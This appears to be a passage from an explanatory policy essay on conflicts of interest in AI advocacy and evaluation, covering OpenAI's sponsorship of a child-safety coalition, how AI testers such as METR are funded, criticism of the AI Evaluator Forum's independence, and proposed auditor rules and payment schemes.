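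By March the ballot measure was on hold and its backers had turned to the legislature, but EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined other organisations in urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. They objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were then suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides or psychiatric hospital stays. A group that shared these objections could have endorsed the coalition's principles that month without realising that OpenAI was behind both the coalition and the measure.

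### Whether a state filing counts as disclosure

The January filing, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), did disclose the connection. The form, on which a limited liability company names its owners, gives the coalition's full name, including the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Journalists and rival campaigners know how to find such records, but the director of a small charity who gets an email about protecting children is unlikely to search for one before replying.

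A public record can therefore expose hidden funding too late to help the people who were asked to take part. They needed to know who was paying before they agreed. The February emails came closer to disclosing this than the March ones, but a line of small print on an attachment is easy to miss, particularly when the email itself names a different sponsor.

Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) shows how simple disclosure can be, with a note in the story itself about Axios' own relationship with OpenAI.

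A coalition's list of members is meant to show lawmakers that independent groups have considered a proposal and support it. If some of the groups would have refused had they known the sponsor, the list exaggerates that support. At least two of the 14 endorsements depended on the groups not knowing that OpenAI was the sponsor. OpenAI could answer that a good principle is good whoever pays to promote it, and that anyone following the issue knew it supported the act, but the list would still exaggerate the groups' support.

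### OpenAI's policy on political advocacy

Two months after the Standard's report, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The statement, dated 1 June, says that groups campaigning on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and should not disguise sponsored campaigns as grassroots ones, a practice known as astroturfing. A University of Michigan professor had told the Standard that the coalition's website fitted the "classic definition" of astroturfing. OpenAI promised to argue for its views "directly, transparently, and in our own name".

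The statement does not mention the coalition. In it, OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs (political groups that can raise unlimited sums) or to "political candidates or campaigns", and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Readers who knew of the coalition might reasonably have wondered how these claims were consistent with OpenAI funding a committee set up to promote a ballot measure. OpenAI may have meant only campaigns for candidates, but it did not explain.

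OpenAI's later conduct on child safety fits the policy better. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom under its own letterhead to support a new child-safety bill, SB 1119, and openly cited its "leadership" on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for a research network. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. In surveys, a company's control over a study lowers trust far more than the size of its payment does, so these terms matter at least as much as the amount.

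The policy also tries to separate the company from its president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that "unduly constrain" AI. OpenAI says they acted in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the group. Brockman later signed the White House safety accord for OpenAI while the group was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

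The donation is better evidence of Brockman's own views than the accord is, because it cost the couple $25 million and the accord created no legal duty. It is weaker evidence of the company's views, but how OpenAI's president spends his money still matters when deciding how far to believe the company's calls for regulation.

### Who pays the people who test AI models

Payments from AI companies and philanthropy support most organisations that test advanced models, according to Brundage and colleagues. The field has perhaps a few hundred full-time staff.

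METR, one of the best-known testers, relies on donations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, which are credits for running them. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations. On its donation page, METR also rules out gifts made by those companies' employees or at their direction.

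| Tester | Main source of money | What it needs from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, excluding employees of leading AI companies | Access to models and internal information, and tokens |
| Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack | A $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving | Access to information about incidents |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, about £66 million a year | Access to models before release |
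| Auditors under the White House accord | The companies they audit | Contracts, and access to systems and staff |

Evaluators who refuse payment from AI companies face less pressure from them, but still need access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in its assessment of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside those companies. METR could not have done this work without their cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may soften a finding because they want access to the next model. Testers usually work under contracts negotiated case by case, and the public rarely sees the terms.

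Government funding does not solve this either. A state institute may have no financial reason to please a company, but it still needs the company's permission when testing is voluntary. In September, for example, Anthropic was free to withhold its latest model from a British safety institute.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that outside testing can be used "where appropriate" to confirm a company's results, add an independent method or bring in missing expertise. If the company decides when outside testing is appropriate, it can avoid a test it expects to fail.

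### Bak-Coleman's criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum

Eight testing and research organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. It now has twelve members. In late 2026 it published an open letter on "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The letter said the companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

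Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the members do not meet that standard themselves. Bak-Coleman, who also led the research on undisclosed industry ties in social-media studies, mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund new evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation.

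Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to the evaluators, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". To make the links feel less familiar, Bak-Coleman imagines the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would consider those evaluators independent just because a charity stood between them and the oil companies.

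The comparison is a good argument against the claim that nonprofit status guarantees independence. But Bak-Coleman's map records connections, which do not show that anyone changed a finding. Some of the links are also weak, since a person who left OpenAI over its safety record might be harder on the company than a stranger. Bak-Coleman expects these objections and answers that the concern is the overall structure and whether the public will accept it, regardless of individual intentions.

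METR's rules address part of the criticism. They bar it from taking payment for evaluations or accepting gifts from AI companies' current employees. METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove. But its short statement on donations does not mention former employees or foundations whose donors own AI shares, the links that worry Bak-Coleman most.

Cutting every tie to the industry would also deprive evaluators of expertise. METR's founder writes that its staff need to understand how companies train their models, so it has to hire people who could otherwise work at those companies. An organisation that refused to hire anyone with industry experience might be very independent but unable to tell whether a company's explanation was true.

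### When donors' wealth depends on AI companies

Donors' fortunes may soon depend even more on AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly the leading AI companies are valued.

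Berger presents the $40 billion as a projection from a model, and it would cover every kind of cause. Even a small share of it could transform a field where a single $36 million grant is large.

Suppose, for example, that a foundation holds $10 billion of an AI company's shares and gives the company's evaluator a $36 million grant. If the evaluator's report lowered the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million, almost three times the grant. It would therefore have a financial reason to prefer a mild report, even if its staff never said so.

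However, this would bias a report only if the foundation put pressure on the evaluator or the evaluator guessed what its donor wanted. A foundation that sold its shares soon after receiving them would have much less at stake. Donors can also bias reports in the other direction. Many AI safety donors give because they fear a catastrophe, so an evaluator may find it easier to raise money by reporting danger than by reporting that a model is harmless.

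### Rules for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would address many of these conflicts. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and their pay would not depend on the audit's result. Auditors would have to wait before joining a company they had audited, as would company staff before joining a firm that audits their former employer. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing and publish their financial ties. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

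Under another of the rules, companies would promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without the evaluator's consent. This would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. Auditors could also plant marked data in a test to help detect whether a company had trained a model on it.

The rule against depending on one client would be harder to follow. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. To stay under 15%, it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, but few companies build the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, or should take on other kinds of work.

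According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, some of its authors test AI models for a living, and Brundage works at AVERI, which former OpenAI employees founded. These ties are a reason to let someone else enforce the rules. The paper proposes a body to audit the auditors, which could withdraw their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. It would be modeled on the American board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

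### Other ways to pay for testing

Rules like these limit the harm from a conflict, but an auditor whose client can replace it next year still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026 but do not recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

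| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Telling contributors and endorsers who is paying | People lending their names or work without knowing the sponsor | The sponsor's influence over the work |
| Independence rules for auditors | Share ownership, pay that depends on results, undeclared ties | The company's choice of auditor, unless the rules remove it |
| A voluntary fund shared by companies | Direct payment from a company to its examiner | Companies' freedom to stop contributing |
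| A compulsory levy on companies | Direct payment, and the threat to withdraw money | Influence over whoever distributes the money |
| Payment by government | Dependence on companies' money | Political pressure, and the need for access |
| An industry-funded testing body | Shopping around for a lenient tester, if all companies must use it | The industry's influence over the body's budget and standards |

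Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. If someone other than the companies assigned the work, no evaluator would have to please a particular client. But the companies would still share some interests, such as cheap tests and lenient standards, and the Forum is their own organisation. As at FAccT, spreading the cost among companies would not end the dependence on the industry.

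A compulsory levy would be more secure because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad report, but it would require a law. Insurers could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would want accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. This works best for harms that insurers cover. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

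The industry would also fund the testing body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July. A single body could hire specialists at industry salaries and apply the same tests to every company. Careless companies would then find it harder to choose a lenient examiner.

Hassabis's model for a testing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private regulator overseen by a government agency. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or expel them. An AI testing body would be less independent than this regulator if membership were voluntary and companies could leave when they disliked a result, or if they could appoint most of its board. Large majorities of Americans support independent safety standards, but they might not regard a body that the companies both funded and controlled as independent.

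None of these payment schemes would have changed what happened with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, because it was a political campaign rather than a test. Clear disclosure in the first email would have let each group decide for itself.

Paying evaluators from a different source would help most if companies also could not refuse to be examined. An auditor with a guaranteed income can still learn very little about a company that denies it access. In Europe, the Commission's new powers to demand documents and test models already solve part of this problem.
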